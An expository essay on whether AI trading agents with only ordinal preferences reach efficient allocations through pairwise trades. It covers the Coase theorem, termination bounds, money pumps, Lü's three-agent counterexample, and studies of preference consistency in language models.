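# Bilateral Trade Among AI Agents with Ordinal Preferences: When Does It Reach an Efficient Allocation?

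## What does it mean for agents to trade their way to an efficient allocation?

A bilateral trade is an exchange between two parties that leaves each with holdings they prefer to their previous ones. Economists have asked since the nineteenth century where a long run of such trades leads. Computer scientists took up the question when they began to build *multiagent systems*, collections of programs that each pursue their own goals. *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, a survey of that field by Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to share out items among agents. In a centralised procedure, such as an auction, one party gathers everybody's preferences and decides who gets what. In a distributed procedure, the allocation results from a sequence of local deals between agents.

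A central decider is not always available. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, point out that it can be hard to find an agent with enough computing power, and enough of the others' trust, to run an auction. When Chevaleyre and colleagues wrote their survey, the degree to which companies delegated industrial purchasing to trading agents was "still low". Now AI agents bargain for people, as in Anthropic's Project Deal. If many of them trade in pairs and nobody oversees the overall allocation, a good allocation has to come from the pairwise deals. Such an agent may well know that its client prefers one thing to another without knowing by how much, so it matters how good an allocation agents can reach using rankings alone.

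### Goods, owners and rankings

Take a finite set of agents and a finite set $R$ of goods. The goods are indivisible, so nobody can own half of one, and each good has exactly one owner at any time. An *allocation* $A$ gives every agent $i$ a *bundle* $A(i)$, which may be empty. No good sits in two bundles and every good sits in one:

$$A(i)\cap A(j)=\emptyset \ \text{ for } i\neq j, \qquad \bigcup_i A(i)=R.$$

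With $n$ agents and $m$ goods there are $n^m$ allocations, because each good has $n$ possible owners. Two agents and two goods give four allocations, and five agents and twenty goods give about 95 trillion.

Every agent ranks all $2^m$ bundles from worst to best. The ranking has to cover bundles, not just single goods, because goods interact. A lens, for example, is little use without a camera. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) sets up a model of this sort and rules out ties, so an agent always prefers one of any two different bundles to the other.

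A ranking like this expresses *ordinal preferences*, which specify which of two bundles is better but not by how much. *Cardinal utility* assigns a number $u_i(B)$ to each bundle $B$, so we can compare the sizes of gains and, if different agents' scales are comparable, add them up. Endriss and colleagues give their agents cardinal utilities, while Lü's agents have only rankings.

### Efficiency and total welfare

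An allocation is *efficient* (or Pareto efficient) if no other allocation makes at least one agent better off without making any agent worse off. Checking this requires only the agents' rankings. *Total welfare*, the sum $\sum_i u_i(A(i))$, makes sense only if the agents have cardinal utilities on a common scale.

Suppose Ada and Ben have a camera and a lens between them. Ada's ranking, from worst to best, is nothing, lens, camera, both. Ben's is nothing, camera, lens, both. Many sets of utilities fit these rankings. In set I, Ada's utilities, from worst to best, are 0, 1, 2 and 20, and Ben's are 0, 1, 2 and 3. In set II, Ada's are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and Ben's are 0, 1, 10 and 11.

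| Ada holds | Ben holds | Efficient? | Total welfare, set I | Total welfare, set II |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| camera and lens | nothing | yes | 20 | 3 |
| camera | lens | yes | 4 | 12 |
| lens | camera | no | 2 | 2 |
| nothing | camera and lens | yes | 3 | 11 |

Three of the four allocations are efficient. The exception is the one where each agent holds the good the other wants more, since both would gain from a swap. The allocation where Ada owns everything is efficient even though Ben has nothing, because any change would take something from her and she ranks every smaller bundle lower. If Ben's ranking were the same as Ada's, all four allocations would be efficient, because any swap that made one of them better off would make the other worse off.

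Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016) observe in *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* that giving all the goods to one agent is always efficient if every agent strictly prefers more goods to fewer. Efficiency is therefore a weak standard, and it does not measure fairness. The economist Amartya Sen remarked in 1970, according to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, that an efficient economy can still be "perfectly disgusting".

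Maximising total welfare is a stricter requirement than efficiency. Under set I, total welfare is highest when Ada owns both goods, and under set II, when each holds their favourite. The rankings are identical in the two cases, so Ada and Ben, knowing only their rankings, would trade the same way in both. No procedure that uses rankings alone can find the highest total in both cases. The allocation with the highest total is always efficient, though, because a change that helped somebody and hurt nobody would raise the sum.

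Trading agents also start out owning goods, and they will refuse any deal that leaves them worse off. If nobody owned anything yet, finding an efficient allocation would be trivial, since one could give everything to Ada. But when Ada starts with the lens and Ben with the camera, the only efficient allocation both would accept is the one where they swap. Aziz and colleagues call the requirement that no agent ends up worse off "individual rationality", and most of the difficulty in their paper comes from it.

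### Why two agents are a special case

In a bilateral trade, agent $i$ gives agent $j$ a bundle $S$ and receives a bundle $T$. Afterwards $i$ holds $(A(i)\setminus S)\cup T$ and $j$ holds $(A(j)\setminus T)\cup S$, and both prefer their new holdings to their old ones. Either $S$ or $T$ may be empty, because an agent may prefer to give away something it dislikes. A *swap* is a trade in which $S$ and $T$ contain one good each.

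Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, call an allocation pairwise optimal if no two traders can redistribute their combined holdings so that one gains and the other does not lose. "Pairwise efficient" means the same thing. They extend the definition to groups of any size $t$, and Pareto efficiency is the case where the group contains every trader.

With only two traders, the two notions coincide because the pair is the whole group. Suppose Ada and Ben are at an allocation $A$ and there is some better allocation $A'$. They can reach $A'$ in one trade, in which each hands over whatever they hold in $A$ but not in $A'$. Because there are no ties, and any change in Ada's bundle also changes Ben's, an allocation that is better for one of them and worse for neither must be better for both. So both accept the trade. If two agents could exchange any bundles they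 liked and have stopped trading, their allocation is therefore efficient.

Agents may fail to reach an efficient allocation unless they can exchange any bundles. Say Ada has a piano and Ben has a guitar and a drum. Ada would give up the piano for both of his instruments but not for either one alone, and Ben would make that trade. If the rules permit only one-for-one swaps, Ada refuses every offer and the allocation stays inefficient.

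Whether agents reach an efficient allocation also depends on the rule for accepting a trade. Lü requires each agent to prefer its new holdings to its old ones, and also to prefer the goods it receives to the goods it gives, compared on their own. Suppose Ada has a camera and a book, Ben has a lens, and Ben would rather have the book. Ada would like to trade the book for the lens because she already owns the camera. But she values a lens alone less than a book alone, so Lü's rule forbids the trade. Two agents can therefore stop trading before they reach an efficient allocation. The broader rule, which requires only that both agents prefer their new holdings, better fits the idea of a mutually beneficial trade, and the two-agent result holds under it.

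An improving trade can be hard to find. Aziz and colleagues consider two agents whose value for a bundle is the sum of their values for its items. The first agent holds one large item that it values at 4. The second holds small items that both agents value at 3, 2, 2 and 1, and it values the large item at slightly more than 4. An improving trade exists only if the small items split into two piles of equal value, as they do here (3 + 1 and 2 + 2). The second agent then gives one pile for the large item and gains slightly, while the first breaks even. Deciding whether a long list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is a classic hard problem, so no fast general test for efficiency exists, even for two agents, unless P = NP. This hardness depends on values with many digits. Aziz and colleagues also give a method that runs quickly for a fixed number of agents and modest whole-number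 values.

### The Edgeworth box

Textbooks usually present two-person exchange with goods that people can divide as finely as they like, and draw it in an *Edgeworth box*, named after Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, who introduced indifference curves in 1881. The width of the box is the total amount of one good and the height is the total amount of the other. Distances from the bottom left corner give Ada's holdings and distances from the top right corner give Ben's, so every point in the box is a complete allocation.

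Suppose Ada and Ben have 10 kilos of rice and 10 of beans between them, and each ranks bundles by the product of the two amounts. (Only the ranking matters, so the square of the product would work equally well.) Ada starts with 8 of rice and 2 of beans, and Ben with 2 and 8, so each has a product of 16. An *indifference curve* joins all the points that a person ranks equally. Ada's and Ben's curves through the starting point enclose a lens-shaped region in which both products exceed 16. Ada would give up a little rice for as little as a quarter of its weight in beans, and Ben would give up to four times its weight in beans to get it. A small trade at any rate in between makes both better off.

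As they trade, the lens between their indifference curves shrinks. It vanishes where the curves touch without crossing, which here happens wherever each person has as much rice as beans. Ada will not accept less than 4 of each, and Ben will not let her have more than 6 of each. Trade can end anywhere between those limits, depending on their bargaining skill, and every possible end point is efficient.

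Lü considers the Edgeworth box an unnatural picture of trade, partly because it assumes that agents can trade any exact quantity. When goods are indivisible, there are no smooth indifference curves whose tangency could identify an efficient allocation. Agents move between finitely many allocations, so an argument about efficiency has to use their rankings of bundles directly.

### The Coase theorem

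The best-known claim about where private bargaining leads comes from the economist Ronald Coase (1960). In *The Problem of Social Cost*, he disputed the view, which he traced to Arthur Pigou, that the state should tax a business that harms its neighbours or make it pay damages. In his main example, a cattle-raiser's steers stray onto a farmer's land. A herd of two destroys 3 tons of crops a year, and a herd of three destroys 6. At $1 a ton, the third steer does $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays that $3. If he is not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two steers, and he gives up that offer if he keeps the third. The third steer costs him $3 in both cases, so he keeps it only if it earns more than that. As long as bargaining is free, the herd will be the size that maximizes the value of production, whether or not the cattle-raiser is liable.

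George Stigler named the Coase theorem in the 1966 edition of a textbook, where he wrote that "under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal". Coase (1991), in the Nobel lecture *The Institutional Structure of Production*, called it the "infamous Coase Theorem, named and formulated by Stigler". Coase never stated it precisely, and Medema (2011), in *The Coase Theorem*, compared about a dozen published versions, some of which contradict each other. Most assume that the law fully specifies who owns what and that transacting costs nothing. They also tend to reach two conclusions, which Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, labels the efficiency claim (bargaining reaches an efficient allocation) and the invariance claim (it reaches the same allocation whoever held the rights at first). As of 2020, economists had no generally accepted formal proof of the theorem.

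The invariance claim fails at once for agents with ordinal preferences. If Ada starts with the camera and the lens, she keeps them, and if Ben starts with them, he does. Lü proves the point with a single good that everyone wants. Medema's own careful statement attaches extra conditions to invariance, on the shape of people's utility functions and on their wealth. What remains for the ordinal model is the efficiency claim: *if every good has a clear owner and bargaining is costless, rational agents who trade privately reach an efficient allocation.*

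The model above meets the conditions in a simple form. Every good has one owner, and trades use up nothing, so the model has none of the transaction costs Coase listed, such as finding out prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts, inspecting goods and settling disputes. The model can also represent some nuisances. Coase argued that people in a market trade rights to perform certain actions, so the right to smoke in a shared office can be one of the goods. This works for two people, but a third person in the office cares which of the other two holds the right, and agents in the model rank only their own bundles.

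Two features of the cattle example do not carry over easily. First, the farmer and the cattle-raiser pay each other in dollars and maximise a sum of money, which is closer to total welfare than to efficiency. Second, the example has only two bargainers, as Medema notes of all Coase's illustrations. That is the only case where pairwise efficiency is the same as efficiency; with three agents, trade between pairs can stop at an inefficient allocation. The claim also assumes that trading ends, which depends on what "rational" means.

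## Does the trading ever stop, and which rationality axioms does that require?

Lü calls an agent's preferences rational if they satisfy three axioms. Write $X \prec_i Y$ when agent $i$ prefers bundle $Y$ to bundle $X$. *Asymmetry* means that an agent that prefers $Y$ to $X$ does not also prefer $X$ to $Y$:

$$X \prec_i Y \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not } Y \prec_i X.$$

*Transitivity* means that preferences carry over from one comparison to the next:

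$$X \prec_i Y \text{ and } Y \prec_i Z \;\Rightarrow\; X \prec_i Z.$$

*Completeness* means that an agent always prefers one of any two different bundles:

$$X \neq Y \;\Rightarrow\; X \prec_i Y \text{ or } Y \prec_i X.$$

Lü leaves out the condition $X \neq Y$. Without it, every agent would have to prefer each bundle to itself, which asymmetry forbids, so no preferences could satisfy all three axioms. The omission doesn't affect his proofs, because they treat an agent's preferences as a strict ranking of all $2^m$ bundles, which is exactly what the corrected axioms describe.

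### Counting the trades

Suppose each agent numbers its bundles from 0 for the worst to $2^m-1$ for the best. In a bilateral trade both traders end up with a bundle they prefer, so each moves up by at least one number, while everybody else stays put. Now add up the numbers of the bundles that all the agents hold. The total can never exceed $n(2^m-1)$, and every trade raises it by at least 2. The agents can therefore make at most

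$$\frac{n(2^m-1)}{2}$$

trades. With three agents and three goods the total cannot exceed $3 \times 7 = 21$, so trading stops after at most 10 trades.

Two agents can reach the limit. Suppose Ada owns a camera and a lens. From worst to best, she ranks the possible holdings as both, camera, lens, nothing, and Ben ranks them as nothing, lens, camera, both. Ada can give Ben the lens, then swap her camera for the lens, then give him the lens again. These three trades match the formula's limit of $2 \times 3 / 2 = 3$.

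Lü proves the same result by counting allocations. If an allocation recurred, any agent that had traded in the meantime would have returned to the same bundle through a chain of improvements. By transitivity it would prefer that bundle to itself, which contradicts asymmetry. So no allocation recurs, and since there are only $n^m$ allocations, there are at most $n^m - 1$ trades. Trading also cannot pause and restart, because once nobody wants to trade, nothing changes that could make them want to trade later.

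For two agents, both arguments give a limit of $2^m - 1$ trades. For larger groups, counting steps up the rankings gives a much lower limit than counting allocations. Three agents with three goods have 27 allocations, so counting allocations gives a limit of 26 trades, while counting steps gives 10. Five agents with twenty goods have about 95 trillion allocations, but they can make at most about 2.6 million trades.

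The counting argument requires only that each trade leave both traders with something they prefer. So rules that forbid some trades, such as allowing agents to swap only one good for one good, cannot make trading go on forever. Lü remarks that trading would stop even if it were costly. The argument does not establish whether the final allocation is good.

The guarantee that trading stops requires a finite number of bundles. In the earlier rice and beans example, Ada starts with 8 kilos of rice and 2 of beans, and she and Ben each rank bundles by the product of the two amounts. If Ada swaps 1.5 kilos of rice for 1.5 of beans, then 0.75 for 0.75, and keeps halving the amount, her product rises from 16 to 22.75 to about 24.4 and on towards 25. Ben's rises in the same way, so both gain from every swap and the trading never stops.

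### Cycles and money pumps

A *cycle* is a series of bundles, each preferred to the one before, that ends where it began. If an agent's preferences are complete but not transitive, they contain a cycle. For some bundles $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, the agent prefers $Y$ to $X$ and $Z$ to $Y$ but does not prefer $Z$ to $X$, so by completeness it prefers $X$ to $Z$.

Two agents with cyclic preferences can trade forever. Suppose Ada prefers a lens to a camera, a book to a lens, and a camera to a book. Ben has the opposite preference for each pair, whatever else he owns. Ada starts with the camera and Ben with the other two goods.

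| | Ada holds | Ben holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | camera | lens and book |
| After one trade | lens | camera and book |
| After two trades | book | camera and lens |
| After three trades | camera | lens and book |

Both agents prefer every trade to keeping what they had, yet after three trades they are back at the start.

The loop requires both agents to have cyclic preferences. If Ben instead ranks the camera above the lens and the lens above the book, he makes the first two trades and refuses to give up the camera for the book. In general, an agent that trades endlessly must eventually return to a bundle it has held before, because there are only $2^m$ bundles. Since it preferred each new bundle to the last, its preferences contain a cycle. An agent without cycles never returns to a bundle, so it can trade at most $2^m - 1$ times. Endless trading therefore requires at least two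 agents with cyclic preferences who trade with each other. If only one agent among $n$ has them, every trade involves at least one of the others, so there can be at most $(n-1)(2^m-1)$ trades, which is 14 for three agents and three goods.

Cyclic preferences can be expensive. In the *money pump* argument, a trader exploits somebody's cycle by charging a small fee for each step. Suppose Ada has the camera and \$30, and a trader has the lens and the book. If Ada's preferences are strong enough, she will pay \$1 to swap the camera for the lens, \$1 to swap the lens for the book, and \$1 to swap the book for the camera. She then has the camera again and \$27. The pump stops after 30 swaps, when Ada has no money left. This is consistent with the result above because the trader's preferences contain no cycle and he gets richer with each swap.

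Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, warn that a counterparty could use such a money pump to take money from anyone who lets an AI model with cyclic preferences choose for them. The amount depends on the cycle. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example of a consumer whose purchases contradict each other. The consumer pays 11 for basket A when basket B would have cost 8, and at different prices pays 9 for B when A would have cost 7. A trader could buy A for 7 and B for 8, then sell them to the consumer for 11 and 9, making a profit of 5.

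The money pump argument assumes that Ada considers each offer on its own. If she remembered starting with the camera, she could refuse one of the swaps and keep her money, but refusing would go against her preferences. Lü defends transitivity in a similar way. An agent that prefers $Y$ to $X$ and $Z$ to $Y$, but not $Z$ to $X$, would reject a direct exchange of $X$ for $Z$ but accept the same exchange in two steps.

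### Ties

Lü holds that a rational agent cannot be indifferent between materially different outcomes. This follows from completeness as he states it. He links it to asymmetry, but asymmetry allows an agent to prefer neither of two bundles.

If agents trade only when both strictly gain, ties in their preferences make no difference to whether trading stops. If they also accept trades that leave them equally well off, trading may never stop. Ada and Ben could swap two novels that both of them like equally, and swap them back, forever. *Object Reachability via Swaps under Strict and Weak Preferences* (Huang and Xiao, 2019) studies a market in which each agent owns one object and may swap it with its neighbours in a network. An agent in this market never gets back an object it has given up if there are no ties, but it can if there are ties and agents accept any swap that does not make them worse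 off. Ties also make it harder to determine whether a particular object can ever reach a particular agent. When the network is a line, a fast algorithm can determine this without ties, but the problem is NP-hard with them.

Trading is still guaranteed to stop if each trade must make at least one of the two agents better off and neither worse off. Tied bundles share a rank number, and each trade raises the total of the agents' rank numbers by at least 1, rather than by at least 2 as when both agents must gain. There can therefore be at most $n(2^m-1)$ trades, or 21 for three agents and three goods.

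### Gaps in a ranking

Trading still stops even if agents have not ranked all the bundles. An agent that has no preference between two bundles declines to exchange one for the other. As long as its preferences contain no cycle, one can number the bundles so that any bundle it prefers to another has the higher number. The counting argument then works as before, with the same limit.

Lü nevertheless regards completeness as part of rationality. He argues that if an agent's preferences don't rank some bundle, they don't determine what it should do when offered that bundle. One can reply that the agent should keep what it has. The definition of a bilateral trade already implies this, since an agent trades only for something it prefers.

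The game theorist Robert Aumann went further in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), calling completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory and doubting it even as an ideal. Later philosophers, among them Joseph Raz in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described a test that distinguishes having no ranking from being indifferent. Suppose Ada cannot choose between a piano and a violin. If she were indifferent, adding a piano stool to the piano would make her prefer the piano, because a small improvement breaks a tie. If she still cannot choose, she has no ranking of the two, and that does not seem irrational.

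Gaps in an agent's preferences are safe only if the agent keeps what it has when it has no preference. Suppose Ada is willing to trade when she has no preference. She might exchange the piano and stool for the violin, and then the violin for the piano alone. She has lost the stool without ever accepting anything she considered worse than what she had at the time. Somebody could now sell her the stool and start again, which makes this a money pump even though her preferences contain no cycle.

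### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Many AI agents run on large language models, which don't come with a preference ranking that researchers can look up, so researchers have to infer one from the models' choices. They usually offer two options at a time and check whether the answers are consistent. Answers form a cycle if, for example, a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons are cycles.

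In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. More capable models produced fewer cycles, and in the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar experiment with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and four kinds of outcome. On average, a single ranking for each model and kind of outcome predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to construct it.

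Models also do fairly well when the options involve money. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten of Meta's Llama models gambles that psychologists had used to look for cycles in people's choices. A typical choice was between a 7 in 24 chance of \$5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of \$4.75. When two gambles are this similar, people may compare only the prizes, but when the gambles are further apart they notice the odds, so their choices can form a cycle. Of 600 statistical tests on 60,000 choices, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and seven of those were for one small model. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. When choices between two pairs implied a ranking of three portfolios, the choice between the remaining pair agreed with that ranking every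 time for four of the models, and 85.7% of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest score.

These figures may make the models look better than they are, because they mostly come from answers that researchers had averaged or corrected. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same portfolio as both option A and option B, seven of the twelve models picked the same letter more than 99% of the time. The researchers therefore cancelled out the effect of position before testing for transitivity. A trading agent lacks this correction unless somebody builds it in, and the way a counterparty words an offer could affect the agent's answer.

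*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how much averaging a model's answers matters. The study asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for every pair of seven moral principles. Repeating this at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely answers fitted a single ranking, which random answers would do about once in 400 sets. But a model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability in every comparison in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 cases. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, but for three of these it matched none of the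 rankings in the separate sets.

The study's questions concerned moral violations, and choices between goods may be more stable. All five models also answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the models' choices more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues did find evidence of stability. They translated their questions into other languages, reworded them, changed the labels and placed them in long software-engineering prompts. The values they inferred for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. This shows that the broad ranking is robust, but many close choices could still flip.

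Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that a language model has a single ranking of options. They asked seven open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. If a model had one ranking plus the same kind of random error for every option, then whenever it tended to choose $X$ over $Y$ and $Y$ over $Z$, it should choose $X$ over $Z$ at least as often as either. The models broke this rule significantly, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

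This objection to Mazeika and colleagues is not decisive, because their method allows more random error for some outcomes than for others, and a model can then break the rule without having any cycles. Chawla and colleagues suggest instead that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. In most cases, assuming several rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as assuming one.

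If an agent switched between rankings, it could trade all the way around Ada's loop even though none of its rankings is cyclic. Suppose it uses each of these rankings, ordered from best to worst, a third of the time: book, lens, camera; lens, camera, book; and camera, book, lens. Two of the three put the lens above the camera, two put the book above the lens, and two put the camera above the book. The agent would therefore accept the swap at each step of the loop two times out of three.

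Even a single ranking does not guarantee that trading stops if the agent follows it unreliably. An agent that chooses a lens over a camera 60% of the time has a consistent ranking in the weak sense that Wasson and colleagues tested, but once it holds the lens, it will agree to trade it back for the camera 40% of the time. Two such agents that keep making each other offers can pass the same goods back and forth without end. The proof that trading stops assumes that an agent never reverses a choice.

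### Do language models leave options unranked?

Forced-choice experiments cannot show whether a model's preferences are complete, because the model has to pick something. Mazeika and colleagues took decisiveness as a sign of completeness. Buchanan and Foster report a "completeness" score, but it measures only how often a model answers with a permitted letter.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers were one of these two. "Equal Preference" suggests a tie, while "Depends" is closer to a gap or to a preference that varies with the situation. The percentages combine the two, and comparisons of abstract values may leave more room for doubt than comparisons of goods. Still, much of the apparent completeness in other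 experiments probably comes from forcing models to choose.

An agent that trades for a client can also fill gaps in the client's preferences. If a client says only that she prefers a camera to a lens and a lens to a book, we can't infer whether she would prefer the camera alone to the lens and the book together. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open-weight model on such questions. On almost every question, all four chose the bundle with the best single item, even when the choice was between one item and twenty, and they usually didn't mention that this was an assumption. This rule gives a complete and transitive ranking, so trading on it would stop, but the client might disagree with many of the trades.

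Asking the model for numbers does not avoid the problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that judge items at various prices from a description of a person's tastes. No set of fixed dollar values for the items could explain the models' judgments, even on average.

A developer can ensure that an agent eventually stops trading even if its preferences are inconsistent. The software around the model can keep a list of the bundles the agent has given up and block any trade that would return one of them. The agent then never holds the same bundle twice, so it makes at most $2^m - 1$ trades, whatever its preferences. However, an agent that gives up a bundle by mistake can never get it back.

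## Do trades between pairs end in an efficient allocation?

Two agents who can exchange any bundles they like stop trading only at an efficient allocation. With three agents, trades between pairs can stop at an inefficient one, as Lü proves with an example that has three goods. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each own one of a camera, a lens and a book. Each agent prefers any two goods to any single good, and all three to any two. They rank the single goods as follows.

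| | Owns | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | camera | lens | camera | book |
| Ben | book | camera | book | lens |
| Cleo | lens | book | lens | camera |

Each agent owns its second choice. Owning nothing is every agent's worst outcome, so no agent will give its good away for nothing, and the only possible trades are swaps. There are three pairs to check.

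- Ada and Ben could swap the camera and the book. Ben would get his first choice, but Ada would get her last choice, so she refuses.
- Ben and Cleo could swap the book and the lens. Cleo would get her first choice, but Ben would get his last, so he refuses.
- Cleo and Ada could swap the lens and the camera. Ada would get her first choice, but Cleo would get her last, so she refuses.

No two of the agents would agree to a trade, so the starting allocation is pairwise efficient. It is not efficient, because all three would have their first choice if Ada gave the camera to Ben, Ben gave the book to Cleo and Cleo gave the lens to Ada.

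Economists say that barter requires a *double coincidence of wants*, meaning each of two people has what the other wants. Here Ada wants Cleo's lens, Cleo wants Ben's book and Ben wants Ada's camera. These wants form a circle, so no two people want each other's goods. All three rankings satisfy Lü's axioms, every good has an owner and trading costs nothing. The Coase theorem's efficiency claim is therefore false if "bargaining" means bargaining in pairs.

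The circle can be any size. Brandt and Wilczynski (2024), in *On the Convergence of Swap Dynamics to Pareto-Optimal Matchings*, describe a market with $n$ agents in which each agent's second choice is the item it owns and its first choice is the item a neighbour in the circle owns. Each agent will trade only for its first choice, so the only exchange that helps anybody includes all $n$ agents.

### Where the agents start

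Ada, Ben and Cleo would end up better off if each started with their last choice, with Ada holding the book, Ben the lens and Cleo the camera. Ada and Ben would swap, which gives Ada her first choice and Ben his second. Ben would then swap the book for Cleo's camera, and everybody would have their first choice. The other two possible opening trades lead to the same result. Of the 27 ways to divide the three goods among the three agents, Lü's starting allocation is the only one where they get stuck although a better allocation exists. Trading from any of the other 26 never leads them to Lü's allocation.

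Even with a single good that everybody wants, the final allocation depends on the starting one. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw distinguishes a "strong" Coase theorem, which claims both that the outcome is efficient and that it does not depend on the starting allocation, from a "weak" one, which claims only efficiency. For agents who rank bundles of indivisible goods and trade in pairs, the strong theorem already fails with two agents, and the weak theorem fails with three.

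Even from a fixed starting point, the result can depend on who meets first. *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* (Beynier, Maudet and colleagues, 2019) gives an example, retold here with the same three goods. Ada and Ben both rank the camera first, the lens second and the book last. Cleo ranks the lens first, the book second and the camera last. Ada has the book, Ben the lens and Cleo the camera. If Ada meets Cleo first, they swap, and Ada gets the camera. If Ben meets Cleo first, they swap, and Ben gets the camera while Ada keeps the book. Trading stops after either swap, and both results are efficient. All three would prefer a third efficient allocation to the starting one, with the lens going to Ada, the camera to Ben and the book to Cleo, but no sequence of mutually beneficial swaps leads to it.

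The starting allocation doesn't matter if each good has exactly one agent who always wants it, whatever else that agent owns, and everybody else would always rather not have it. Every good then ends up with the agent who wants it, however many agents and goods there are. Lü's condition is slightly too strict, because it allows only two agents and one good that one of them wants and the other would rather be without. But few markets meet even the broader condition, because people usually trade things that more than one of them wants.

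Money can also make the starting allocation matter less. The economist Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1995, in a result that Lü cites, that the final division of a resource is independent of its initial division if preferences are *quasi-linear*. This means that an agent with goods $Q$ and an amount of money $m$ has utility

$$U(Q,m)=v(Q)+m,$$

so an extra dollar is worth the same to the agent whether it is rich or poor. Suppose the camera is worth \$50 to Ada and \$80 to Ben. If Ben has it, he keeps it, because Ada will not offer more than \$50. If Ada has it, Ben buys it for something between \$50 and \$80, assuming he has enough cash. The camera ends up with Ben in both cases, although he has less money in the second.

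Now suppose Ben's wealth affects how he values the camera. If he has to buy it, he will pay at most \$40, because the purchase would use up most of his savings. If he already owns it, he will not sell for less than \$80. No trade takes place in either case, so the camera stays with whoever had it first. Hurwicz argued that quasi-linear preferences are necessary for the result as well as sufficient, but later economists have questioned whether they are necessary.

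### The formal trading rule

Lü's rule does not only require both agents to prefer their new holdings. If agent $i$ gives agent $j$ a bundle $S$ and receives a bundle $T$, the rule also requires

$$S \prec_i T \quad\text{and}\quad T \prec_j S.$$

The usual rule leaves out this condition, which stopped an agent with a camera and a book from swapping the book for another agent's lens.

The two agents are stuck because no permitted trade is acceptable to both. Let $a$ be the camera, $x$ the book and $y$ the lens. Agent 1 has $\{a,x\}$ and would rather have $\{a,y\}$, but it ranks $\{x\}$ above $\{y\}$. Agent 2 has $\{y\}$ and ranks $\{x\}$ above $\{y\}$ and $\{y\}$ above $\{a\}$. Assume also that both agents like having more goods and that agent 1 prefers its two goods to the lens alone. Lü's rule forbids swapping $x$ for $y$, although both would gain. Agent 2 will not accept $a$ for $y$, agent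 1 will not give up both its goods for $y$, and neither will give anything away.

The extra condition ignores what the agents already own. That makes no difference if an agent's preference between two goods never depends on its other possessions, because the agent then prefers $T$ to $S$ exactly when trading $S$ for $T$ improves its holdings. It also makes no difference when each agent owns one good, as in Lü's three-agent counterexample, which therefore holds under both rules. The extra condition only adds more allocations where trade gets stuck. Lü drops it when he replaces trade between pairs with group deals, called "ideal exchanges", and compares whole holdings only.

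The formula also has a logical slip. It requires that if a mutually beneficial trade exists, some two agents exchange some bundles in the next step, but not that these are the agents and bundles in the beneficial trade. An exchange that nobody wants would therefore satisfy it. Lü's proofs assume that agents make only beneficial trades, and the formula should require this.

### Can foresight solve the problem?

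In the three-agent counterexample, Ben can break the deadlock by making a trade he dislikes. He gives Cleo the book and takes the lens, his last choice. He then trades the lens to Ada for the camera. Everybody now has their first choice, as they would after a single three-way exchange.

Ben's first exchange is not a bilateral trade as defined earlier, because he prefers the book to the lens. Allowing such exchanges also breaks the proof that trading stops, because the proof relies on every trade raising the total of the agents' rank numbers. Here the total is 6 at the start, still 6 after Ben's first exchange, and 9 after his second. Agents who accept temporary losses might therefore trade in circles, even if their preferences are consistent.

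Ben also has to know much more than an agent who only compares two bundles. He has to know that Ada prefers the lens to the camera, and expect that she will still have the camera and be willing to trade when he gets to her. If he is wrong, he is stuck with the lens, because Cleo now has her first choice and will not trade back.

His ranking does not determine whether the risk is worth taking. Suppose he believes that the second trade will happen with probability $p$. He should take the risk if

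$$p\,u(\text{camera})+(1-p)\,u(\text{lens})>u(\text{book}),$$

where $u$ is his cardinal utility. If the camera, book and lens are worth 2, 1 and 0 to him, he should go ahead if $p$ is more than 50%. If they are worth 10, 9 and 0, he should go ahead only if $p$ is more than 90%. The ranking is the same in both cases. An agent with only ordinal preferences has a clear reason to accept a temporary loss only if it is certain that the later trades will happen.

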